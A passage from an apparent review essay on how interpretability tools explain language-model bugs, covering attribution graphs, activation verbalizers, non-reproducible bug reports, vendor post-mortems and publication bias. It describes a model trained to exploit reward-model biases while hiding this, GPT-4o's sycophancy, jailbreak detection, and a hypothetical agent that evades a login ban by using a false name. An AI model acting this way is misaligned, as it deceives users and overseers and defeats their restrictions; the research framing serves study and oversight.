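which approaches zero as n grows. Nearly all the weight falls on the copies. In these models, a token's position affects the weights but not the values that the first layer averages, so the average over many identical copies is the same as the value of one. After a long run, the first layer therefore produces almost the same output as it would for a single word with nothing before it. Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this result and found that, in practice, a few hundred repetitions were enough to bring the two outputs close together.

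To check the mechanism, the researchers switched off the responsible neurons, and the abnormally large values shrank. They found similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. Their explanation also suggested a new way to cause the failure. If the first layer treats some different tokens as similar, a sequence of those tokens should set off the same process without any exact repetition. They built such sequences, which they call a "cluster attack", and these induced attention sinks. A targeted patch reduced both problems without harming performance on other tasks.

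This is probably the best supported of the eight explanations. Many changes inside a model could suppress a known mistake by chance, but an incorrect explanation would be much less likely to identify new inputs that cause it. Public access to the models' weights made the work possible. ChatGPT shows the same failure, but outsiders can't look inside it to check whether the cause is the same.

### How much the tools added

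Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked whether an NLA was needed to come up with the causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported. They took the three Claude Opus 4.6 bugs from the NLA paper, along with a fourth behaviour that is not a bug, planning rhymes in poetry. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, for their five best hypotheses, ten times per model. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the published cause.

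| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |

Both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten samples for every behaviour. For the three bugs alone, they included it in their first three guesses in 56 of 60 samples, and guessed it first in 48. The models had no access to Claude Opus 4.6's activations or training data. Their training cutoffs were before the NLA paper appeared, so they could not have memorised its conclusions.

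That safeguard is weaker for the poetry example, because Lindsey and colleagues had already published the same finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. More generally, the people who wrote all four descriptions knew the answers. Even a description that never mentions the cause can draw attention to the relevant details, which an investigator starting with a long transcript would have to pick out. The test would be more convincing if people who did not know the causes had written the descriptions.

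Even so, the results seriously challenge the idea that in these cases an NLA produced explanations nobody would otherwise have considered. The researchers who studied answer thrashing report that they had the hypothesis before they used the tool, which rules the idea out for that case. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could usually produce an approximately correct hypothesis about an unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses.

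Guessing a cause is not the same as confirming it. Claude Opus 4.5's first guess about the language switching was wrong in seven samples out of ten, so a developer who acted on it would usually have pursued the wrong cause. A list of 100 guesses is of limited use without a way to choose between them. For the misreported tool result, deliberate deception and an earlier calculation were both plausible, and the attribution graph was evidence for the calculation. Karvonen and colleagues accept this point, and argue that developers of interpretability tools need to improve the ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. In their main experiment, however, tools that read activations did not help an investigator predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

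Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a different reason for valuing the NLA's output. It included references to Russian although nobody had asked about languages, and they find it hard to imagine what question would have led another tool to the same observation. They also think an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question, because the question can suggest a plausible reply. This is a reasonable argument for taking the Russian references seriously. But the researchers confirmed the cause by finding the faulty training data, and anyone at Anthropic who had guessed the cause could have looked for the same data without an NLA. The tool may have saved them time by giving them an idea of where to look first. Comparing how long two teams take to investigate the same bug, one with the tool and one without, would be a fair way to measure that benefit.

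### Causes that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether older explanation methods would reveal an artefact to someone who did not already suspect it. They added artefacts to training images and trained image classifiers to rely on those artefacts. They tested methods that highlight influential parts of an image, measure the influence of a chosen concept, or rank training examples by influence.

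These methods were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of an image could also wrongly suggest that a normal classifier depended on an artefact. An explanation could therefore support a user's correct suspicion about an artefact, but might give similar support to a wrong one.

Later work on language models had a more encouraging result, although it also involved a planted flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI investigators the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that puts chocolate into recipes. Its creators had trained it on documents about a fictitious study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those biases while hiding this. Investigators with an NLA could identify this cause without the training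 data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools, and SAEs did not reliably help.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the investigators found. In a typical successful run, an investigator first got the model to display an odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then used the NLA to find a cause they had not known about.

Karvonen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this success will carry over to natural failures. The traces of a planted flaw often have no obvious connection with the prompt, so an investigator can search for whatever looks out of place. In the natural cases they studied, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a variable name in code. Both the variable name and the mistake may well appear in a tool's output, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

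## Why repeatable failures that fit the tools are the ones explained

Researchers used attribution graphs on four of the eight bugs with published explanations, including the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues, who studied that model, estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their paper concentrates on the successes, so they admit that its cases are a biased sample.

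The estimate is useful because it counts failed attempts, which most published case studies don't. But it is a success rate among attempts, like the 41% in the invented example, not among all bugs. The researchers chose the prompts, and many of the behaviours they studied, such as naming a state capital or writing a rhyme, were not mistakes. They also warn that the figure is hard to quantify precisely. Even in successful cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

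The researchers tried to run their validation experiments only after settling on a case, so that they would not pick cases because the experiments had worked. Their choice still depended on whether the graph made sense to them.

The speed of the method probably strengthens this selection. When a graph is readable, an experienced researcher can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, although checking it can take longer. Someone who can screen prompts this quickly has little reason to spend a week on an unreadable graph when the next prompt might produce a clear one. This is a sensible way to explore a model, but it leaves the failures with unreadable graphs unexplained.

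An unsuccessful attempt can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model had planned a rhyme in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned a word for which their tool had no feature, and the graph looks the same in both cases.

### What an attribution graph needs from a failure

Lindsey and colleagues list situations in which the method they used gives no insight. These include long prompts, long chains of internal reasoning, prompts with obscure or disguised content, behaviour that no single output token captures, and questions about why a model did not do something. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, explain the technical reasons and give examples.

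An attribution graph explains why a model chose one token, so it suits mistakes concentrated in a word or two, such as a wrong number or the wrong author's name. When a reply flatters the user for four paragraphs, no single token contains the mistake. Researchers could trace one flattering word, but they would learn why the model wrote that word at that point, which may have little to do with why the whole reply was flattering.

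Long prompts produce graphs that people struggle to read. Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers can prune more heavily, but they lose part of the explanation. For one made-up acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several versions of the same graph using a completeness score, which measures how much of the influence on the graph's important nodes comes from features that remain in it. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27.

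The method also depends on features that the replacement model has learned. Where the replacement fails to reproduce the original's activity, the researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, but scrambled the capital letters and some of the words. The model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. People who want to get around a model's safeguards often disguise their requests, so this weakness affects a type of failure that developers particularly want to understand.

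The graphs also don't explain attention. They show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but it did not show the interesting part, how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". A model that quotes the wrong clause of a contract could easily be another such case, since the mistake would lie in which text the model attended to.

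Explaining why a model failed to do something is harder still, because the graphs show only active features, and tens of millions of others are inactive on any given prompt. To narrow these down, the researchers compare pairs of similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the unknown Michael Batkin, and focus on features that are active in at least one of the two. This works best when they can find a prompt that closely resembles the failing one but on which the model behaves well. If a failure occurs only in one complicated conversation, there may be no obvious prompt to compare it with.

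### How closely the replacement model follows the original

Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model's most likely next token was the same as the original's. On random prompts from an open source dataset, their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model matched the original 50% of the time.

The test left out the easiest tokens, which the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the match across all text would probably be higher. It also left out every token the original model predicted incorrectly, so the 50% figure doesn't measure how well the replacement model reproduces mistakes, which is what matters most for explaining bugs.

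A graph for an individual prompt uses a version of the replacement model that is corrected with error nodes and the original model's attention patterns, so that its output matches the original's exactly. To test whether the mechanisms match too, the researchers made the same change inside both models and measured the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The differences grew substantially over later layers. An explanation that depends on a long series of internal steps is therefore less secure than one that depends on a few.

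The graphs are still a useful source of hypotheses and a good guide to which experiments to run. When the researchers switched off features in the original model, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

Features can also be narrower than researchers would like. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, although many features promoted the word in particular contexts. Researchers who trace a bug to one feature on one prompt may therefore find different features behind it on another. They can group related features by hand, but they need several examples of the failure to know which ones to group.

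### Which limits newer tools have eased

By 2026, researchers had eased several of these limits. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from a prompt through the model's earlier output to its later output, so it can cover a whole answer. Its graphs connect pieces of text rather than internal features, so they could show that a wrong answer depended on a particular sentence in the model's reasoning, but not how the model turned that sentence into the answer. Anthropic's researchers have also extended their own graphs to attention, by splitting the attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies attribution to benchmark failures that nobody picked by hand.

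NLAs change the requirements more because they describe activations in free text. Researchers don't need to choose an output token or have a ready-made feature for every concept.

| What the method needs | Attribution graph | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| One output token to explain | Yes | No |
| A short prompt | Usually | No |
| Learned features for the relevant concepts | Yes | No |
| Access to the model's internals | Yes | Yes |
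| Separate experiments to confirm a cause | Yes | Yes |

The language-switching bug in Claude Opus 4.6 shows why this flexibility matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could follow references to Russian through a conversation, starting long before the model wrote anything in Russian. An attribution graph for the first Russian word would have started at the end of that process, and researchers would have had to trace the influence back from there.

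But reading a long transcript this way produces a lot of text, because the verbalizer can write several short passages for every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could search this text for the names of languages because they already knew what the model had done wrong. A search term would be harder to choose for a less distinctive failure, such as slightly bad advice.

NLA output is also an incomplete record of an activation. The researchers measure the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

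FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation is missing. The NLAs also read only one layer, in the middle or later part of the model, and could miss a cause that is represented more clearly elsewhere.

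Invented details remain a problem, although the researchers can spot some of them. Even when a description gets the theme right, its specifics are often wrong. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in it. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes. This is reasonable, but it favours causes that persist over many tokens, and a cause that appears briefly at one token might be mistaken for an invention.

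Even with these developments, researchers still need access to the model. Building an NLA requires the weights of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained NLAs for several popular open models. Outsiders can now use these to study those models' failures, but they can't do the same for Claude or ChatGPT, whose weights aren't public. The published explanations reflect this division, since Yona and colleagues, Transluce and Sandoval all worked on models with public weights.

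### Why rare failures resist experiment

To test a suspected cause, researchers compare how often a failure occurs with and without some change. This takes few runs if the failure is common and a great many if it is rare. Suppose a failure normally occurs with probability p, and the change reduces this to q. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

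for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the change halves a failure rate of 50%, researchers need about 55 runs of each version. If it halves a rate of 1%, they need about 4,700, and if it halves a rate of 0.1%, about 47,000. This is affordable for one-line answers but not for agents that work for hours on each task.

Researchers who have the model's weights can sometimes avoid this problem. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before one is selected. If researchers have saved the exact text that preceded a mistake, they can feed it back to the model and measure how an intervention changes the probability of the wrong token, even if the model rarely chooses it. This lets them study a one-in-a-thousand mistake with a handful of runs.

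The shortcut depends on having a token to measure and a complete record of what the model received. It is much less useful when a failure develops through dozens of small choices, none of which is clearly wrong. It also fails if the model's behaviour depended on something missing from the record, such as a saved memory from an earlier conversation or a web page that has since changed. Researchers can still study a rare failure if it has a decisive token and a complete record, or a diffuse failure if it happens often enough to test, but a failure that is both rare and diffuse is very difficult to study.

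### Bug reports that developers can't reproduce

Software engineers have dealt with irregular failures for much longer, and their bug databases show how many reports are set aside because nobody can reproduce the failure. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) covers 188,319 reports from six databases, including those for the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse. Developers had marked 17% of the reports as non-reproducible at some point. The share ranged from 4% for a commercial company's apps to 28% for Firefox.

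Reports of non-reproducible bugs stayed open about three months longer on average than other reports, although they attracted a similar number of comments and participants. Developers later marked only 3% of them as fixed. The researchers checked a sample of those marked fixed and found that about a third had no code change attached, so they estimate that developers explicitly repaired about 2% of all non-reproducible bugs.

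Many of the other 98% probably did not remain in the software. The researchers classified 1,643 non-reproducible reports by cause and found that 45% described problems that had probably disappeared when developers fixed something else. Another 12% arose because users and developers disagreed about how the software should work. The label "non-reproducible" is also unreliable, since some developers used it for reports they considered irrelevant or unimportant.

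Among the non-reproducible reports that could still describe real problems, few involved random behaviour. Failures that came and went unpredictably accounted for only 3% of all non-reproducible reports, compared with 24% for differences between the user's set-up and the developer's and 14% for missing information. In one case, a Firefox user's problem vanished after the user removed and reinstalled some extensions. The software may have behaved consistently on that user's computer, but the developer was testing it under other conditions.

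Most chatbots select each token partly by chance, so the 3% figure probably understates how much randomness matters for language models. But the larger categories have close parallels in chatbots. A reply can depend on the deploying company's instructions, documents the user uploaded and the model version. A user who posts a screenshot of a strange reply usually provides very little of this information, so a researcher who tries to reproduce it could get a different reply even from a model that always selects its most likely token.

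Even a serious failure can be ignored if engineers can't reproduce it. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues describe a security flaw that let anyone post on other people's Facebook pages. The person who discovered it told Facebook, but its engineers ignored the report because it didn't have enough detail for them to reproduce the problem.

*Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2022) compared reproducible and non-reproducible bug reports from Firefox and Eclipse. Active contributors to a project were more likely than other people to submit reproducible reports, and reports with attachments were also more likely to be reproducible. In a small user study, 13 developers typically closed non-reproducible reports or asked for more information. If the same holds for language models, bugs that developers notice are more likely to reach the experimental stage than equally serious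 ones that ordinary users notice.

This selection then affected research on software bugs. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues point out that most earlier studies looked only at reports marked as fixed, and so ignored non-reproducible bugs. Interpretability case studies have the same limitation, but software researchers could go back to the databases and count what they had missed.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

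Developers sometimes publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong with a product and how they fixed it. Post-mortems are a selected sample too, since companies tend to write them about failures that have become embarrassing. But that selection has little to do with interpretability tools, so post-mortems are a helpful comparison.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model went too far to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

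OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they could not yet describe the failure precisely enough for OpenAI to act on it, and the company gave more weight to the positive results.

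In training the model, OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings may have favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report testing it by retraining the model without the suspected changes.

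The post-mortem mentions no examination of the model's internals. An attribution graph would have been a poor fit because the problem was a change of tone across huge numbers of conversations. An NLA might have been more useful, for example to compare how the old and new versions represented the same user, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not publish theirs until a year later. OpenAI could also end the immediate harm by restoring the old version, without knowing the cause. Developers with such a quick remedy have less reason to do the kind of investigation that becomes an interpretability case study.

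### Faults in the servers that ran Claude

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic investigated, and by 12 September it had identified the causes and put fixes in place, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). The causes were three separate bugs, none in the model's weights.

InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's post-mortem of three bugs. A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour. Anthropic had also misconfigured some of its servers, which corrupted the output of three models. The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It interfered with a step that picks out the most likely next tokens, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two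 weeks.

Users had noticed that something was wrong, but the bugs overlapped, and each one produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Anthropic described the result as a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". The same prompt to the same model could have received a good answer from one server and a bad one from another. As with the Firefox user's extensions, the result depended on the set-up, but here users couldn't see the part that mattered.

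Some users had apparently suspected that Anthropic was saving money by making the model worse. *17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company denying that it ever reduced quality because of demand or server load and blaming "infrastructure bugs alone". The accounts of the investigation describe no use of interpretability tools. Such tools could have helped to rule out a fault in the model, but explaining the model's features would not have led engineers to a routing rule.

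The corrupted output shows why a failure's appearance is a poor guide to its cause. The misconfigured servers sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A user might have described this in much the same words as the bug in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which switched from English into Russian or Chinese. But the inserted characters came from a server setting, while the language switching came from faulty training data, and only the switching left a trace in the model's internal representation of the user. Researchers who collect only cases in which an interpretability tool reveals a cause will miss failures that look similar but have nothing to do with the model itself.

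### Agents that act on real websites

Both post-mortems concern the quality of a model's replies. Researchers would face further difficulties with a model acting as an agent on real websites. Suppose a developer asks an agent to collect records from a government website but forbids it to log in, and the agent requests them under a false name instead.

A log of the agent's steps would show that it had worked around the restriction instead of stopping. That might justify a precaution, such as cutting off its internet access, but it would not explain what inside the model caused the workaround. The cause could be a strong tendency to finish tasks, a misunderstanding of the restriction or a belief that the website was part of a simulation. Those causes would call for different changes to training.

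If an agent sent a false request to a government office, the failure would be hard to study in a controlled experiment. The agent may take many steps before the mistake, and each step depends on what a website returned. Researchers can't responsibly send the office more false requests to find out how often the failure happens. They can replay a saved record up to the moment of the mistake, which may reveal why the model took the final step, or build a copy of the website and let the model start again. But a model that recognises the copy as a test may behave differently, in which case the researchers would be explaining its behaviour in the test instead of the original failure.

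## Which attempts get written up

After investigating a failure, researchers decide whether to publish the attempt and what to show. These decisions can bias the record even if the failures were chosen fairly. For the eight bugs, the closest figure to an attempt count is Lindsey and colleagues' rough success rate for attribution graphs, which isn't limited to bugs.

A full count of attempts would include the number of failures a team tried to explain and the number of analyses it ran on each. If researchers try four tools on one failure and report only the three that agree, the agreement looks stronger than it is. Anthropic's explanation of the misreported tool result depends on agreement between tools, so it would help to know whether the researchers tried any others. Nothing suggests that they left out a conflicting result, but readers can't check whether they did.

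Abandoned attempts are also awkward to write up. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, sorts failed research into flawed methods, sound experiments that find no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. An unexplained bug usually belongs in the third group, because an unreadable graph may reflect a weak tool or a complicated cause. Lee warns that a large number of low-effort failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. That is a fair objection to publishing every abandoned attempt in full, but not to counting them, since a team can report in one sentence that, for example, it tried to explain 40 failures and gave up on 31.

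### The most striking output of many

Researchers also select what to show within a case study. An NLA can produce 200 descriptions from a transcript of 200 tokens, and a figure has room for a few. Karvonen and colleagues, whose tests found no benefit from tools that read activations, note that applied investigations can focus on "unusually specific or surprising tool outputs". They offer this as a reason their tests might understate the tools' value, since a surprising output may contain more information than an average one. But a tool's errors can also be surprising, so someone who looks for the most surprising output is more likely to pick an error.

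Suppose that an NLA mentions deception by mistake in one description out of 100. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mention in n descriptions is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is 87% for 200 descriptions. (Neighbouring tokens tend to produce similar descriptions, so the real figure would be lower.) Suppose also that if the model really were planning to deceive someone, half of the descriptions would mention it. A mention at one token that the researchers chose in advance would then be 50 times as likely if the model was planning deception as if it wasn't. If they read all 200 descriptions and report only that they found a mention, that report is just 1.15 times as likely, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

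The researchers could recover most of the lost evidence by reporting how many descriptions mentioned deception. They should expect about 100 mentions if the model was planning deception and about two if it wasn't. Anthropic did something similar for the language-switching bug by searching the descriptions of five transcripts for several languages and comparing the results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this problem. The researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. They tested many measurements of its activations for a correlation with the reviews' sentiment and marked every one that passed the usual 5% significance threshold. Some passed, as in the salmon study, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests.

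Their next experiment revealed an error that this correction doesn't fix. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They did this for the real BERT and for 100 copies with random weights, and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (1 + number of random copies)

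Probes on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. This is probably because a random network still passes along information about which words it received, and a probe can learn from the words. The test takes fairly little compute, since 20 random copies are enough to get p below 0.05.

SAEs have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs trained on random networks often scored about as well as SAEs trained on real ones, including on automatic ratings of how interpretable their features were. This doesn't mean that features in real models are meaningless, but a researcher who can choose from thousands of features will probably find some that look meaningful, whether or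 not they matter to the computation.

The transcript in a case study of a model bug raises the same difficulty as the words in the film reviews. If the transcript discusses deception, a description that mentions deception may only reflect the model's input. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards lack a transcript-only baseline, so readers generally can't tell how much evidence the tools added. They suggest that future investigations separate what a reader can see in the transcript from what only the tools reveal.

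It is still reasonable to follow up a striking output. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, from the tests it recommends. The problem is using the output that suggested an explanation as the main evidence for it. Anthropic avoided this in the language-switching case by finding faulty training data that matched its hypothesis.

### Casper's charge of cherry-picking

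In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper accused interpretability researchers of cherry-picking. Casper's example was feature visualisation, a technique that generates images that make a particular neuron in an image-recognition network respond strongly. Casper compared the images at the top of a well-known 2017 article with random ones from a public collection and found the random ones much less clear.

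Casper admitted to starting papers with flattering examples too, and accepted that they help readers build intuition. But Casper objected to papers that argued from one chosen example to the next without a systematic test. A large network contains a huge number of possible subnetworks, so a researcher who searches enough of them may find one that fits an appealing story. Casper also complained that several prominent papers did not explain how their authors had chosen which tasks to study.

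The replies mostly did not address the charge of cherry-picking. One commenter defended the 2017 article on another point, arguing that generated images can show which aspect of a photograph a neuron responds to. Casper agreed that the generated images could supplement real photographs, but still wanted tests on concrete tasks. Another reader welcomed the criticism and hoped to hear from people more optimistic about the field.

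Some researchers now acknowledge that they selected their examples, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Karvonen and colleagues label the four examples in their 2026 post as hand-picked and link to 20 randomly selected investigations, so readers can see whether the four are typical. Even the random ones come from behaviours that an earlier screening step had flagged as unexpected. But Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) still list cherry-picking as a pitfall in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, citing Casper.

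### Negative results from the laboratories that build the tools

Anthropic develops interpretability tools, uses them on its own models and reports some of the results in documents that accompany its products. It therefore has reason to favor cases where the tools worked when choosing what to publish, and perhaps cases with a reassuring explanation. But it also has reason to find out which tools fail, since it relies on them to check its models. These incentives alone don't show how selective a laboratory is, so it helps to look at the evidence laboratories have published against their own methods.

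The best-known example is from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that linear probes, a simpler method, outperformed SAEs at detecting prompts from users with harmful intentions. The test included jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe trained directly on the activations was nearly perfect. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples, and one based on about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. SAEs did help the researchers notice misleading patterns in their data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

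After putting a lot of work into SAEs, the team scaled back its basic research on them and speculated that the field had over-invested in the method.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe on this task, and that researchers had often chosen applications where interpretability had little chance of being useful. A DeepMind researcher replied that the change of direction was based on several failed applications, and that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs worked as well as people had hoped. Both points are reasonable. Selection can exaggerate a tool's value through convenient case studies or understate it through tests that don't suit the tool.

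Smith and colleagues published these results as an informal post because they did not think the work was a good fit for a paper. Google DeepMind had done the same in 2024 with a progress update, inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates, that included negative results and small investigations below its standard for a paper. Someone who reads only formal papers would miss results like these.

Some negative results are written up formally. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025), presented at a major machine learning conference, reported that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks such as detecting poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features in an artificial test where the true features were known.

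These publications are strong evidence that laboratories don't hide every result that makes their tools look bad. But they test a method on a defined task, where a poor score is publishable, and an unexplained bug gives researchers much less to write about. A laboratory could be candid about a tool's average performance and still publish only its successful case studies, so the negative results don't make up for the missing attempt counts.

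### No measured rate for machine learning

Nobody appears to have measured what share of negative results in machine learning goes unpublished. Measuring it would require a list of studies compiled before anyone knew the results, like the archive that Franco and colleagues used to study survey experiments. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that publication bias is a problem and praises a workshop devoted to unexpected negative results, but does not estimate how many go unpublished.

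Surveys of other sciences offer only a rough guide. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers in 2024 for *The state of null results*. Of those who had produced null results, 68% had shared them or tried to, and 30% had submitted them to a journal. The breakdown by subject has no category for computer science, and researchers who care about null results may have been more likely to respond.

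*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2013) found no negative conclusions in 43 papers that introduced new methods. This count doesn't show how many failed studies are missing, because the researchers may have improved each method until it worked. Psychology allows a better comparison because some of its journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Lee cites research in which 44% of 71 such papers reported positive results, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose the early-acceptance format for riskier ideas.

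The closest evidence from machine learning comes from one subfield, which uses neural networks to solve equations related to fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

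McGreivy and Hakim also compared 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods on speed or computing cost with 60 articles about a technique that experts know to be slower. A comparison with standard methods on speed or cost appeared in 80% of the first group's abstracts and 8% of the second's. The selection criteria partly explain this gap, because an article could enter the first group only if it reported such a comparison somewhere. Of the seven articles in the second group that reported one, five put it in the abstract, a rate close to the first group's. The other 53 never reported how their method compared on speed or cost, which is more telling than the gap between abstracts.

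All 60 articles had been published, so even this result concerns what researchers leave out of papers, not how many papers never appear. It makes selective reporting in interpretability more plausible, but it doesn't measure what share of failed attempts researchers publish, so the 10% assumed in the invented example is still a guess.

### A proposal for auditing interpretability research

Lan and colleagues start from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. To deal with such conflicts, they propose a public platform where researchers can post criticisms, replications, and partial or negative results at any time. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines, and software would trace each claim back to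 the experiments and assumptions behind it. Their guideline against cherry-picking is to evaluate a method on random or complete sets of data and report the cases where it fails.

In one imaginary example, auditors check a study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. They reproduce the main results, but notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure how much higher the model scores "urgent" than "non-urgent", several components that had seemed important make no difference or even push the model toward "non-urgent". Repeating the original analysis would not have exposed this mistake, because it would have used the same wrong measure.

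Researchers may have little reason to spend time on this work, so the platform would give them public credit for reviews and partial contributions. Lan and colleagues also expect some people to object that standards would restrict a young field. They respond that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They acknowledge that the platform depends on active users, whom they have not yet recruited.

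The platform would improve matters by giving researchers somewhere to post abandoned attempts to explain a bug. But if they chose which attempts to post, the posted attempts would also be a selected sample. For a reliable count, researchers would have to register each attempt before they knew its outcome. Lan and colleagues suggest that auditors could ask whether researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, but they don't make registration a condition of using the platform.

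Access is another obstacle. Lan and colleagues propose that auditors collect the exact model, code and evaluation data early in an audit. Outside auditors could obtain the model for the 9.11 bug, but would need Anthropic's cooperation for the three bugs in Claude Opus 4.6.

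## What happens when the failures are not hand-picked

Two studies from 2026 come close to meeting Lan and colleagues' guideline against cherry-picking. One started from wrong answers on standard tests, and the other from ordinary conversations with chatbots. Many cases dropped out of both studies, but the researchers reported much of what they discarded and why, so readers can work out how the selection affects the results.

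### Wrong answers on four benchmarks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, by Tan, Zhang and colleagues, covers 926 failures on four benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, GAIA2 whether it can act as an agent with tools such as a calendar and a messaging app, MATH whether it can solve maths problems, and EvalPlus whether it can write working code. The failures came from small models in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The researchers used a model with 4 billion parameters for GAIA2 and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion, for the other three benchmarks.

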